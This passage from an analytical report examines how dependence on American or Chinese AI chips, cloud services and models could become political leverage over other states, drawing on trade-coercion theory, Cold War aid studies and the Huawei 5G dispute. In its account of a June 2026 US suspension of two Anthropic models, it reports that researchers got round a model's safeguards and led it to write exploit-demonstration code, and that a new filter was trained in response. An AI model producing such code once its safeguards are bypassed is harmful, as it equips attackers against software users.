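The immediate effect on speed may be smaller than that rise suggests. If the 26% took no time and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. A leader that reached 90% a year before its rival could gain a great deal in that year, unless a shortage of chips for experiments slowed its research.

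The evidence on the gap between the United States and China is mixed. Epoch AI's figures for the first half of 2026 show that the American share of new computing power is rising. But Segal counts 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones in 2024, a ratio of 2.7 to 1, while Stanford HAI's early count for 2025 has a ratio of 1.7 to 1. More computing power has not yet produced a matching lead in the number of notable models, although such counts weight minor and major advances equally.

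In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models also shrank by two or three months between 2025 and 2026. If automated research were already helping closed-model developers pull ahead of everyone else, the lag should have grown.

A follower can shorten its lag and still fall further behind in ability. Suppose the ability of the best models doubles every year and a follower is eight months behind. The leader is then about 1.6 times as capable. If progress accelerates so that ability doubles every three months, a follower only four months behind faces a leader about 2.5 times as capable. Governments should therefore consider what the leader's models can do that older ones can't, as well as how old the alternatives are.

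### A growing lead alongside cheaper access

A leader can pull ahead while everyone else's access to a given level of ability improves. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that was far faster than the average rate.

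Winter-Levy and Leicht observe that each new generation of frontier systems has taken more computing power to run. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because the newest model can cost more to run than its predecessor even as last year's level of ability gets much cheaper. They also write that any strategy's success depends on how much better the frontier is than the second-best option, which depends partly on whether followers can stay only a year or so behind.

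The answer depends on what the AI is used for. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters gains little from a better one once the model is good enough, and falling costs soon make such a model affordable. The office can buy from either power, or download a model, without worrying much about who leads. A cyber defence agency has to keep up with attackers who may have the newest models, so last year's model may be useless to it, however cheap. Companies that compete with American or Chinese ones are somewhere in between, depending on how much a slightly better model helps them win business.

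A government might therefore want close ties with the leader for cyber defence and still hedge in most public services. Whether it can do both depends on the leader's terms. In an interview with Reed, Anton Leicht warns that countries without frontier AI may remain customers "or worse", because a dominant power could demand land or a military base from a state with no economic leverage. Cheap access to older models offers little protection against such demands.

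In the worked example, automated research favours joining the leader because it raises *p*, the chance that one power wins outright. Cheaper second-best models favour hedging because they increase its advantage if nobody wins. If that advantage grew from 10 to 20, *p* would have to exceed about 0.63 for joining the leader to be the better choice.

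## How does dependence on a foreign AI stack become political influence?

A government may side with an AI power because losing access to that power's chips, cloud services or models would be too damaging, even if it does not expect that power to win any race. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of influence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany used trade to gain power over its smaller neighbours.

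### The power to interrupt

Hirschman saw two ways in which trade makes a country powerful. Imports can strengthen it directly, for example by supplying fuel for its army. Trade can also give it influence over its partner, because either government can stop the trade. If stopping would hurt one side much more than the other, the side with less to lose can ask for favours in return for continuing. In 1938, Germany and Bulgaria both gained from their trade, but Bulgaria had far more to lose if it stopped. Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's.

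In Hirschman's account, a country's influence over a weaker trading partner grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. A supplier therefore has little influence over an office that uses its AI model all day but could switch to another in an afternoon, and much more over a country whose hospitals would need two years to move to another cloud provider.

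Influence can also work without a threat. Hirschman noted that people who earn their living from trade with a country tend to argue at home for good relations with it. A software company that builds its products on an American model has a similar reason to lobby its government against a quarrel with Washington. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that economists have since tested some of Hirschman's predictions on modern data.

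### Hubs that a government can use

Hirschman mostly had pairs of countries in mind. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a country can also gain power from its position in a network, and they call using that power "weaponized interdependence". In many global networks, most traffic passes through a few hubs. Banks, for example, arrange international payments through the messaging service SWIFT. Increasing returns and lock-in make such hubs hard to replace.

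A government that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that can exercise it, can collect information that passes through the hub or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect. In 2019 they judged that the United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it, if they agreed among themselves. The United States could also obtain information from American internet companies, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut off another state.

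The AI stack has hubs that let a government collect foreigners' data and hubs that let it cut off their access. The CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand foreign customers' data from American cloud providers. Closed models may create similar records. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Export-control law also lets Washington cut foreigners off from a model, a power it lacked over the internet.

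Network power extends beyond trade between two countries. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America. Similarly, if a hospital buys software from a Japanese company and that software runs on an American cloud, an American decision could cut off the hospital's access.

Farrell and Newman limit their argument to networks that need shared infrastructure. A commodity with many sellers has no hub to control. A downloaded open-weight model is closer to such a commodity, because its developer cannot see what users ask it or switch it off.

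### How scale turns into power

Companies build these hubs to make money, but in doing so they unintentionally give governments a political tool. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why the most efficient networks are also the most useful for coercion. Their leading example is a single worldwide payment system, which is convenient because everyone can pay everyone else. Its success leaves every other system small and inconvenient, so a country that loses access has only poor substitutes.

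In one model, a foreign firm can accept the demands of the leading power, or hegemon, and keep using everything that power supplies (its "inside option"), or refuse and do without those supplies (its "outside option"). The most the hegemon can extract, whether in money, policy changes or political concessions, is the difference between what the firm would earn under each option, before counting the cost of meeting the demands.

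A hegemon can widen the gap between its products and the alternatives by improving its own or making the others worse, so it has a reason to be generous as well as threatening. A subsidy that made American AI cheaper would benefit foreign customers at first, but it would also increase what they stood to lose.

A hegemon that controls several products can threaten to withhold them all at once. Suppose losing American chips would do a country 10 units of harm and losing American models would do it 3. The country would refuse a demand that did it 11 units of harm if Washington threatened to withhold only one of the two, but might accept if Washington threatened to withhold both. This makes a package of chips, cloud and models from one country politically riskier than the same products bought from different countries, even if the package is cheaper.

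Small differences in market share can make a large difference to a supplier's power. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a supplier with 95% of a market has far more power than one with 85%, because its customers have almost no alternative. They add that a rival with even a 10% share could protect a medium-sized economy from much of the dominant supplier's pressure.

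In the demand formula used to measure power, the harm from a cut-off depends on how much the customer spends on the product, what share comes from the hegemon and how easily other suppliers can replace that share. The rough calculation here assumes that replacement is moderately easy (an elasticity of substitution of 3).

| Share bought from the hegemon | Effective price after a cut-off, compared with before |
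|---|---|
| 99% | 10 times |
| 90% | 3.2 times |
| 81% | 2.3 times |

The rival's first nine points of market share reduce the harm far more than its next nine. Chips are still near the top of this table for most weaker states, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. A modest increase in the supply of Chinese chips could therefore weaken American influence well before China caught up. But those chips would have to be available for export, and a small supplier could meet the needs of one customer much more easily than those of 50 at once.

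### A customer with two suppliers

The 2024 model has one hegemon. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds a second and uses American and Chinese chips and AI as its example. Each power has one industry that makes inputs, such as chips, and another that uses inputs from both powers to make products for the rest of the world, such as AI services. The second industry's costs fall as it produces more.

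The other countries are of two types. "Allies" can use only one power's products, because of geography or some other fixed constraint. "Boundary" countries use both. The game has three stages:

1. Each power decides how much to tax or restrict sales of its inputs to the other.
2. Each power threatens to withhold its products from other countries unless they make a payment or concession, or change how much they buy from each side. Each country accepts or refuses.
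3. Firms produce and sell.

A boundary country's profit from buying both products is

*m*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> − (*κ*/2)(*x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>²) − *K* *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the amounts it buys from each power. The margins *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the value of the first unit from each power minus its price. The *κ* term makes each further unit worth less than the one before. *K* measures how far the two products can substitute for each other. It is positive if they are substitutes, zero if they serve separate purposes, and negative if each makes the other more useful.

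The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose *κ* is 1 and *K* is 0.5, which makes the products partial substitutes. With a margin of 10 on each product, the country buys 6.7 units from each supplier and gains 66.7. If one supplier cuts it off, it buys 10 units from the other and its gain falls by 16.7 to 50.

| Margins (leader, rival) | Units bought | Total gain | Cost of losing the leader | Cost of losing the rival |
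|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 6.7 and 6.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 12, 8 | 10.7 and 2.7 | 74.7 | 42.7 | 2.7 |
| 14, 6 | 14 and 0 | 98.0 | 80.0 | 0 |

The most a supplier can demand for continued access is what the country would lose without it. When the leader's margin rises from 10 to 12 and the rival's falls from 10 to 8, the leader's power more than doubles. At 14 and 6, the country no longer buys from the rival, and it would lose 80 of its 98 if the leader cut it off.

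The country's total gain rises down the table, so growing dependence looks beneficial until someone exploits it. How a country divides its purchases is also a poor guide to its safety. In the middle row, the country still buys a fifth of its units from the rival and might seem well diversified, but it would lose 57% of its gain if the leader cut it off.

Economies of scale push countries down this table. Suppose all customers are alike, and each unit that the average customer buys from a supplier adds 0.25 to that supplier's margin by lowering its costs. If the margins would be 9.33 for the leader and 7.33 for the rival without this effect, they become 12 and 8 with it. The gap between them doubles from 2 to 4, and the cost of losing the leader doubles from 21.4 to 42.7. If each unit added 0.4 instead, margins of 8.4 and 6 before economies of scale would be enough to produce the last row,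 where the rival sells nothing.

A single small country can't do much about this, because its purchases barely change either supplier's costs. It can become more dependent each year without changing its policy.

### Why the two powers try to contain each other

Chinese AI limits what Washington can demand of other countries because they can fall back on it. Making that fallback worse would increase American power even if American AI did not improve. In *The Great Game*, Clayton and colleagues call this containment. A power can contain its rival by restricting sales of inputs, such as chips, to the rival and by demanding that other countries buy less from it. The second method also raises the rival's costs by reducing its scale.

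Whether containment is worthwhile depends largely on how similar the two products are. Suppose the United States withholds chips, which lowers the Chinese margin from 10 to 9 in the country where both margins were 10.

| Overlap between the products (*K*) | Cost of losing American AI, before | Cost of losing American AI, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate uses) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
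| 0.5 (partial substitutes) | 16.7 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 (close substitutes) | 2.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

If Chinese and American AI products serve separate purposes, Chinese AI can't replace American AI, so damaging it would bring Washington no influence and reduce American chip sales. If the products are close substitutes, neither power can demand much at first, but each gains a lot by weakening the other's product, because a customer that loses one will rely much more on the other.

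The model predicts that the powers will accommodate each other when their products overlap little. Washington might even encourage other countries to buy Chinese AI, because each sale would increase Chinese demand for American chips. A power whose own product is unattractive to customers also has less reason to contain its rival, because it has little influence to build on.

American and Chinese AI models are close in performance, so this theory predicts containment. American chip controls fit that prediction but are weak evidence for the theory, because Washington also has military reasons to keep advanced chips from China. In 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and then allowed them again, which might reflect the tension between power and profit that the theory describes, or just a change of mind.

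Timing would be a better test. If influence over other countries is an important motive, American pressure on Chinese AI should increase when Chinese models become more attractive to those countries, even if China's military use of AI stays the same.

Open-weight AI models make the contest less symmetrical than it is in the theoretical model. When a Chinese firm releases one, other countries have less to lose from an American cut-off, but Beijing can take little away from them later. Such releases can therefore reduce American influence without increasing Chinese influence by the same amount.

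In the basic model of *The Great Game*, a country choosing between the rival powers cannot build its own AI, and the paper only sketches how one might add that option. How the rivalry affects these countries' welfare depends on whether the powers are containing or accommodating each other.

### Why firms create more dependence than governments want

A country might become more dependent even if its government sees these risks, because companies make most of the purchases. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) study a hegemon that can pressure either a country's firms or its government. Washington, for example, could press the Dutch company ASML to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales.

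In their model, some firms use both the hegemon's product and an alternative from elsewhere, and the alternative becomes more productive as more of them use it. A firm that drops the alternative makes it slightly less productive for the others, but the firm considers only its own costs. The hegemon can exploit this by dealing with firms one at a time.

Suppose 100 firms use a Chinese cloud service. While they all use it, the service is worth 10 to each firm because local engineers know it well. If most firms left, it would be worth only 4 to any that stayed. American AI is worth another 5 to each firm, but Washington threatens to withdraw it from any firm that keeps the Chinese service.

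A firm that thinks the others will give in expects 5 from American AI and 4 from a half-abandoned Chinese service, so it gives in too. All 100 firms end up with 5 each, although they would have had 10 each if they had all refused. A government deciding for all of them would refuse, because the firms would get a total of 1,000 by refusing and 500 by giving in.

But a government has more to lose than these firms do. If Washington could also cut off the country's hospitals, at a cost of 600, refusing would cost the country 1,100 to save 1,000, so the government would give in. The hegemon gains by pressing the government when the hegemon has a strong hold over one part of the economy and wants a change in another. Clayton and colleagues find that pressing firms becomes more attractive when economies of scale are large, as they probably are in AI.

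The reasoning in models of firms under pressure also applies to ordinary purchases. A company that chooses an American cloud because it is 5% cheaper doesn't consider that a local provider loses a customer and becomes a slightly worse option for everyone else. Nor does the company bear the political consequences if its government later has to make a concession to keep the service running. The country bears both harms, so firms will tend to buy more from the leading supplier than their government would like.

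A government could correct this by subsidizing the alternative or requiring essential services to keep a second supplier. But it may choose the wrong alternative to support, and it would be asking companies to pay for protection against an event that might never happen. If many governments protect themselves separately, everyone could also end up with smaller, less efficient systems.

### The June 2026 suspension

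The clearest case so far of a government cutting foreigners off from AI models began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and given Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

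The order took effect immediately, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order made no exception for allies, so British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

The letter cited national security without giving details. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot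 AI, could produce the same demonstration. The order therefore withheld little or nothing that foreign users could not have obtained from China, at least for the behaviour that prompted it.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, while foreign partners still had to wait. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

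Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give US officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious misuse and set aside computing power for government research. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

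The harm to foreign users was probably limited. Anthropic's other models and those of its American competitors stayed available, so customers only had to use the next best model instead of Fable 5 for less than three weeks. By contrast, "losing the leader" in the table of two suppliers means losing all American AI for good.

Other governments' reactions are hard to document. Brookings refers to "rapidly growing suspicions about American trustworthiness" and cites the suspension as proof that the risk to middle powers is real, but it doesn't quote any government's response to the order. The European Union joined Pax Silica in late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. European governments may still have been concerned, since the decision to join must have taken some time to prepare. Governments that want access restored also have a reason to complain quietly, and Hirschman's theory suggests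 they would be cautious in this way.

The suspension showed that Washington could cut off access to the models, but it was not an attempt to gain political influence. Washington asked foreign governments for nothing, so they could not get the models back by making a concession. Successful coercion might be much less visible, because a government that gives in to a private threat never suffers the cut-off. Counting cut-offs will therefore underestimate how much influence dependence provides.

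### What a cut-off costs the power that imposes it

*The Great Game* assumes that a hegemon loses nothing by carrying out a threat, because each country it might punish is a tiny part of the world market. The June order did the United States far more harm than cutting off one small state would have, because it stopped sales of a leading American product at home and abroad, and American companies had to find replacements along with everyone else.

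A suspension does lasting damage to Washington's leverage if customers come to trust American AI less or invest in alternatives. In the earlier example, the country with margins of 12 and 8 would concede up to 42.7 to keep American AI. If a suspension led it to value that AI at 11 instead of 12, because the service might disappear again, the most it would concede would fall to 32.7. If it also spent money improving the alternative, raising that margin from 8 to 9, the figure would fall to 28.2. This small loss of trust and modest backup would together remove about a third of Washington's leverage.

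Clayton and colleagues conclude in their article on geoeconomics that a hegemon can benefit from credibly limiting its own use of coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives and the hegemon's network stays large. Washington could commit to publishing its criteria for suspending an AI model, giving advance notice and allowing appeals. Anthropic asked for something similar when it objected to the order, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Christopher Padilla, a former American export-control official quoted by Paubox, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

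A leading power has less reason for restraint if it expects to lose its position anyway. In *The Great Game*, Clayton and colleagues suggest, without modelling it, that a rising competitor might make the leading power more demanding, even towards its allies, because it has less future influence to protect. If American officials thought Chinese chips would soon be good enough for most customers, they might prefer to use their leverage while they still had it.

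Unpredictability can also weaken a supplier's influence, because a threat changes a government's behaviour only if the government knows how to avoid the punishment. The June order gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers but no guidance on how to stay in Washington's favour, so it probably reduced their trust without gaining Washington any influence.

Future cut-offs could do less harm to the power that imposes them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with such controls could comply with a similar order without cutting off its American customers. Washington could then target only one country, which would make a threat against that country more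 credible.

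## How much political alignment does dependence buy?

Hirschman argued that dependence gives a supplier influence, but he did not measure how much. Economists have since tried to measure it, mostly with data on trade, aid and votes at the United Nations. They find that dependence moves a government's foreign policy towards the supplier's, usually by a small amount and seldom enough to make the government switch sides.

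None of these studies covers AI. The closest technological precedent is the dispute over whether to let the Chinese company Huawei supply 5G mobile networks.

### Aid and trade threats in the Cold War

*Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) studies how the United States and the Soviet Union competed for countries outside both blocs between 1955 and 1985. The sample covers Africa, Latin America, non-communist Asia and a few European countries.

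In their model, each superpower can pay a country through loans and grants (carrots) or threaten to stop trading with it if it moves too far towards the other side (sticks). The country then chooses a position *a* between 0, complete agreement with Moscow, and 1, complete agreement with Washington:

log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) = *π* + *β* log *c* − *β*\* log *c*\* + *φ*(*P* − *P*\*)

Here *π* reflects where the country would stand without outside influence, and *c* and *c*\* are American and Soviet aid. *P* and *P*\* are the percentages of its consumption that the country would lose if each superpower stopped trading with it. The terms *β*, *β*\* and *φ* measure how strongly aid and threats work. The logarithm on the left makes countries near either end harder to move.

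Only the difference between the two threats matters in this equation. A country that would lose 3% of its consumption if Washington ended trade and 2% if Moscow did is under the same pressure as one that would lose 1% if Washington ended trade and nothing if Moscow did.

Meyer and Wesseler used votes in the UN General Assembly to place countries on the line. Countries give up little when they cast these votes, but the measure does track some choices that involve greater sacrifice. Countries one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) closer to the United States were 38 percentage points more likely to boycott the 1980 Moscow Olympics. Chile moved about one standard deviation away from the United States after it elected the socialist Salvador Allende in 1970, and moved back after the 1973 coup.

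Simply comparing aid with votes would be misleading, because a superpower may give the most aid to countries whose support it is losing. Meyer and Wesseler therefore looked for changes in aid and trade that had causes other than political alignment.

For aid, they multiplied the change in a superpower's spending on a region by each country's past share of that spending. Suppose Washington cut its aid to Latin America by $100 million. A country that usually received 10% of the region's aid would expect to lose $10 million, and one that received 1% would expect to lose $1 million. If the first country then aligned less closely with Washington, the cut is a plausible cause, as long as it came from a change of priorities in Washington and not from events in the region.

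For trade dependence, they used the cost of air freight, which fell almost tenfold between 1955 and 1990. Cheaper air freight helped most where the sea route to a superpower was much longer than the air route, so trade changed for reasons of geography. This method works only for countries with a coast.

They found that doubling aid moved a country's political alignment by about 2.5% of a standard deviation. A neutral country would go from 0.500 to 0.505, roughly 1% of the way to the average NATO member. Even very large payments had modest effects. The more than fivefold rise in American aid to Egypt after the 1978 Camp David accords explains around 10% of Egypt's shift towards Washington, and Soviet money for the Aswan Dam explains about 2% of its earlier shift towards Moscow.

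Doubling US aid to a country has the same effect as raising its trade dependence on the United States by 5% of Mexico's current level. For the average country, that increase equals extra trade with the United States worth about 3% of GDP. If the effect kept growing in proportion to dependence, a neutral country as dependent as Mexico would move to about 0.60, a quarter of the way to the average NATO member on the model's logarithmic scale.

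Both estimates are uncertain. At the top of the trade estimate's 90% confidence interval, the effect is about twice the central estimate, so dependence at Mexico's level would move a neutral country about halfway to the NATO average. For aid, when Meyer and Wesseler looked separately at President Jimmy Carter's cuts to military aid for Latin America, they found an effect about twice as large as their main estimate.

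The study found only weak evidence for the domino theory's prediction that a change in one country's political alignment spreads to its neighbours or trading partners. The effect of aid faded about three years after it was promised. Because the sample leaves out both superpowers' allies, it can't show what keeps a country like Japan aligned with Washington.

### Who received the largest payments

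The United States and the Soviet Union gave the most aid to countries where both had some economic power. Egypt and Jordan were among the largest recipients. The United States gave little aid to Mexico, which depended heavily on American trade, or to Mali, which traded much more with the Soviet Union. Of the 113 countries that received aid from either superpower, 72 received it from both.

In the model, this pattern results from a contest between the superpowers. Where one dominates, the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little need to pay. An extra payment makes more difference when they are more evenly matched. The pattern has reasonable statistical support. In three of the four versions of the test, payments peaked where the United States had a moderate lead in trade power, but in the fourth the pattern could be due to chance.

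The superpowers spent a lot for such small effects. Meyer and Wesseler estimate that the political benefits of aid were worth about five times its cost to the United States. But they infer how much the US government valued each country from how much it spent there, assuming that it spent sensibly and only for political reasons. Their estimate therefore can't be used to judge whether the aid was a good investment.

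In the same model, using data from 2015 to 2019, a complete shutdown of the American aid agency USAID would move the average recipient 0.035 points towards China on the 0-to-1 scale. China would respond by reducing its own aid in most recipient countries, because it would face less competition. If AI works the same way, a weaker state that loses one power's offer of cheap chips or models may get a worse offer from the other.

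### Trade and political friendship since 1970

Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020) studied a longer period and many more pairs of countries in *International Friends and Enemies*. They measured a country's economic dependence on a partner by how much the country's real income would rise if the partner became more productive, then asked whether countries that grew more dependent began to vote more like their partners at the UN.

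China's growth after its 1978 reforms provided one test of whether dependence brings political alignment. Across 119 countries between 1980 and 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in dependence on China was associated with a rise of 0.26 standard deviations in the similarity of a country's voting to China's. Isolating the part of the change that came from China's own growth roughly doubled the estimate. But dependence explained only about 5% of the differences between countries in how far their voting moved towards China's.

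Their other test used the falling cost of air travel and covered pairs of countries from 1970 to 2012. A one-standard-deviation increase in dependence raised voting similarity by 0.094 standard deviations. They also found similar results for strategic rivalries and formal alliances.

These estimates don't separate pressure from shared interests. A country that sells copper to China gains when China grows, and might support Chinese positions without fearing that China would stop buying. Kleinman and colleagues also found that the volume of trade between two countries was a poor substitute for their measure of dependence.

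Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, come closer to measuring the ability to threaten. For each sector, they compare the share of each country's imports that comes from the other, and give more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Suppose country A gets 60% of its imported chips from B, and B gets 5% from A. That gap of 55 percentage points counts five times as much if the elasticity of substitution is 2 (hard to replace) as if it is 10 (easy to replace).

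Between 2001 and 2021, a one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of power was followed by 38.4% more official contact between the two countries the next year, or 18.8% more at the median. The data include 19 million events, from requests for meetings to military threats. The effect was stronger when this power came from goods with few substitutes, which suggests that chips would matter more than most imports.

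More contact does not necessarily mean more obedience. Liu and Yang say they cannot assess what the contacts achieved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

They also found that governments act to reduce their exposure. When a close election in country A worsened its relations with country B, B tended to gain trade power over A, mainly by importing less from A. Dependence can therefore lead a state to please its supplier, but it can also lead the state to buy elsewhere, at least where other suppliers exist.

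### Which countries rejected Huawei?

From 2018, the United States pressed other governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, arguing that the Chinese government could use the company for spying or sabotage. Huawei denied this. The governments' choice resembled one between AI suppliers, because a foreign company would supply and maintain the technology for years.

The best quantitative study, *The US Way or Huawei?* (Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen, 2023), used news reports to classify the positions of 70 of the world's larger economies towards Huawei in October 2021. Six had banned Huawei completely, 23 had imposed considerable restrictions or had major operators that avoided it, 23 were open to it, and 18 were using it without apparent restrictions.

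Military ties with the United States predicted these positions best. The table shows the estimated chance of each extreme position when one tie goes from its lowest to its highest value in the sample and the other two stay at their averages.

| Tie to the United States | Chance of unrestricted use | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Number of American troops in the country | 44.4% → 5.1% | 2.2% → 25.3% |
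| Share of arms imports from the United States | 31.5% → 7.5% | 3.7% → 18.1% |
| Alliance or partnership (no → yes) | 40.7% → 20.4% | 2.1% → 6.0% |

Trade mattered much less. Countries that bought a larger share of their imports from China were more accepting of Huawei, but exports to China and trade with the United States made no clear difference. Distance from Beijing had no clear effect either, which counts against the simplest version of Walt's argument about proximity.

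The number of American troops in a country was the strongest predictor of a Huawei ban, but it still left governments a lot of choice. A country with as many troops as any in the sample had about a 75% chance of not fully banning Huawei. South Korea hosts a large American force but was open to Huawei, and the Philippines, a treaty ally, used it without apparent restrictions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Decoupling Chinese Technology and US Alliance Management* notes that Washington's three closest Asian allies responded differently from one another, with Australia's ban the most direct.

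Christie and colleagues tested military ties, trade and measures of national power in three separate models, so they did not compare these explanations directly. They also did not measure how threatening each government considered China. India and Vietnam have no defence treaty with the United States, but both have territorial disputes with China, and both restricted Huawei or had operators that avoided it. Some governments host American troops because they fear a neighbour, so troop numbers may reflect that fear as well as American influence.

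Commercial interests could matter as well. Sweden banned Huawei before it joined NATO, but it is also home to Ericsson, one of Huawei's main competitors.

Washington's campaign against Huawei may have become more effective as more countries rejected the company. The IMF (2026) argues that network effects amplified American pressure in Europe, because each country that rejected Huawei made its technology less valuable to others. This is plausible, but the example illustrates the effect without measuring it. The effect may also have been limited, since common technical standards let a phone network built by Huawei connect to one built by Ericsson or Nokia.

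### Equipment already in place

The study of 70 countries did not account for how much Huawei equipment each country already had, though installed equipment is probably the closest parallel to a running AI system. Individual cases suggest that it mattered. Chatham House's *Who's Afraid of Huawei?* (2019) pointed out that Australia and the United States could take a hard line because their networks had been largely free of Huawei since 2012. Britain had used its equipment since 2005, and removing it would have been very expensive and risked years of delay.

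In July 2020 Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks, telling operators to stop buying the company's equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. After new American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips, British officials had concluded they could no longer be confident in the security of its products. The United States had changed Britain's decision partly by making the Chinese supplier less reliable, an example of what Clayton and colleagues call containment.

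Germany moved much less. In *The "Huawei Saga" in Europe Revisited*, Rühlig (2025) describes the agreement Germany reached in July 2024 as largely symbolic. Chinese companies supplied about 60% of the equipment in Germany's radio access network, the part that connects phones to the rest of the system, and Rühlig expected that share to hold until at least 2028. An American ambassador had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with Germany, but Washington did not follow through.

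This case also shows a weakness in the statistics. The study of 70 countries puts Germany in the second most restrictive group, even though most of its radio equipment was still Chinese. A government's stated position can therefore suggest much more change than has happened in its networks.

Britain, Germany and Japan had to balance an American alliance against extensive trade with China. *Non-decision Decisions in the Huawei 5G Dilemma* describes how they avoided giving a clear answer to the two powers' incompatible demands.

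Germany depended on Huawei but did not side with China. It stayed in NATO and continued to host American bases. The installed equipment helped protect Huawei's place in Germany's network, but there is little sign that it led Germany to support Beijing on other issues. A country could similarly find an AI supplier very hard to remove and still oppose that supplier's government.

### What carries over to AI

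UN votes may be a poor guide to what an AI power could obtain. A government gives up little by changing a vote, so it might do so under pressure that would never persuade it to accept a military base. On the other hand, a power might save its influence for a few demands that matter more than votes. After Peru moved to expropriate an American oil company in 1968, Washington threatened to suspend sugar trade with Peru, and the two sides reached a compromise. Peru could make that concession without changing sides in the Cold War, so it might have little effect on Peru's UN votes.

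Donors can also easily adjust aid in small steps, and a government that loses some of it can cut spending gradually. But losing a cloud provider can stop a service at once if the country has no replacement ready.

Meyer and Wesseler assume that countries can replace a superpower's goods fairly easily, with an elasticity of 5. The next table shows how much this assumption matters, using a simplified version of their formula that covers only imports. The example is a country that spends 1% of its total consumption on one power's AI and does not depend on the rival power in a similar way.

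| Elasticity of substitution | Consumption lost in a cut-off | A neutral country moves from 0.50 to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (easy to replace) | 0.25% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.53 |
| 1.5 (hard to replace) | 2.0% | 0.56 |

The loss is eight times as large in the last row as in the first, although the country spends the same amount. AI could therefore give a supplier more influence than its share of trade suggests. But even in the last row, the country moves only about 15% of the way to the average NATO member.

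Moving it the whole way would take a threat to about 13% of its consumption. The largest loss the United States could have imposed on any country in 1970 was 2.57%, by Meyer and Wesseler's measure. The Cold War data can't show whether the effect stays proportional at such extremes, where a government might fear collapse and give in completely.

The Huawei case is closer to AI in some ways, but the choice over AI could be harder. A country that rejected Huawei could buy from Ericsson or Nokia, which belong to neither power, whereas one that rejected American AI chips would have no comparable third supplier. The case is also evidence of whether Washington could keep a Chinese product out, rather than of how far a country will follow the power whose technology it already uses.

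The evidence so far suggests that dependence nudges states towards alignment but does not show that it compels them to bandwagon. A supplier might still get its way on a single issue, because one concession usually does a government less harm than a cut-off would. A power could more plausibly compel a state to align with it on all issues if the state cannot run essential services without that power's AI, has no rival supplier, and relies on the same power for its defence.

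## What have states done since both powers began recruiting?

Since December 2025, the United States and China have each founded an international AI group and invited other governments to join. Weaker states now face a public choice while both powers want their support, so one can compare what they did with what each theory predicts.

### What Washington offers and asks

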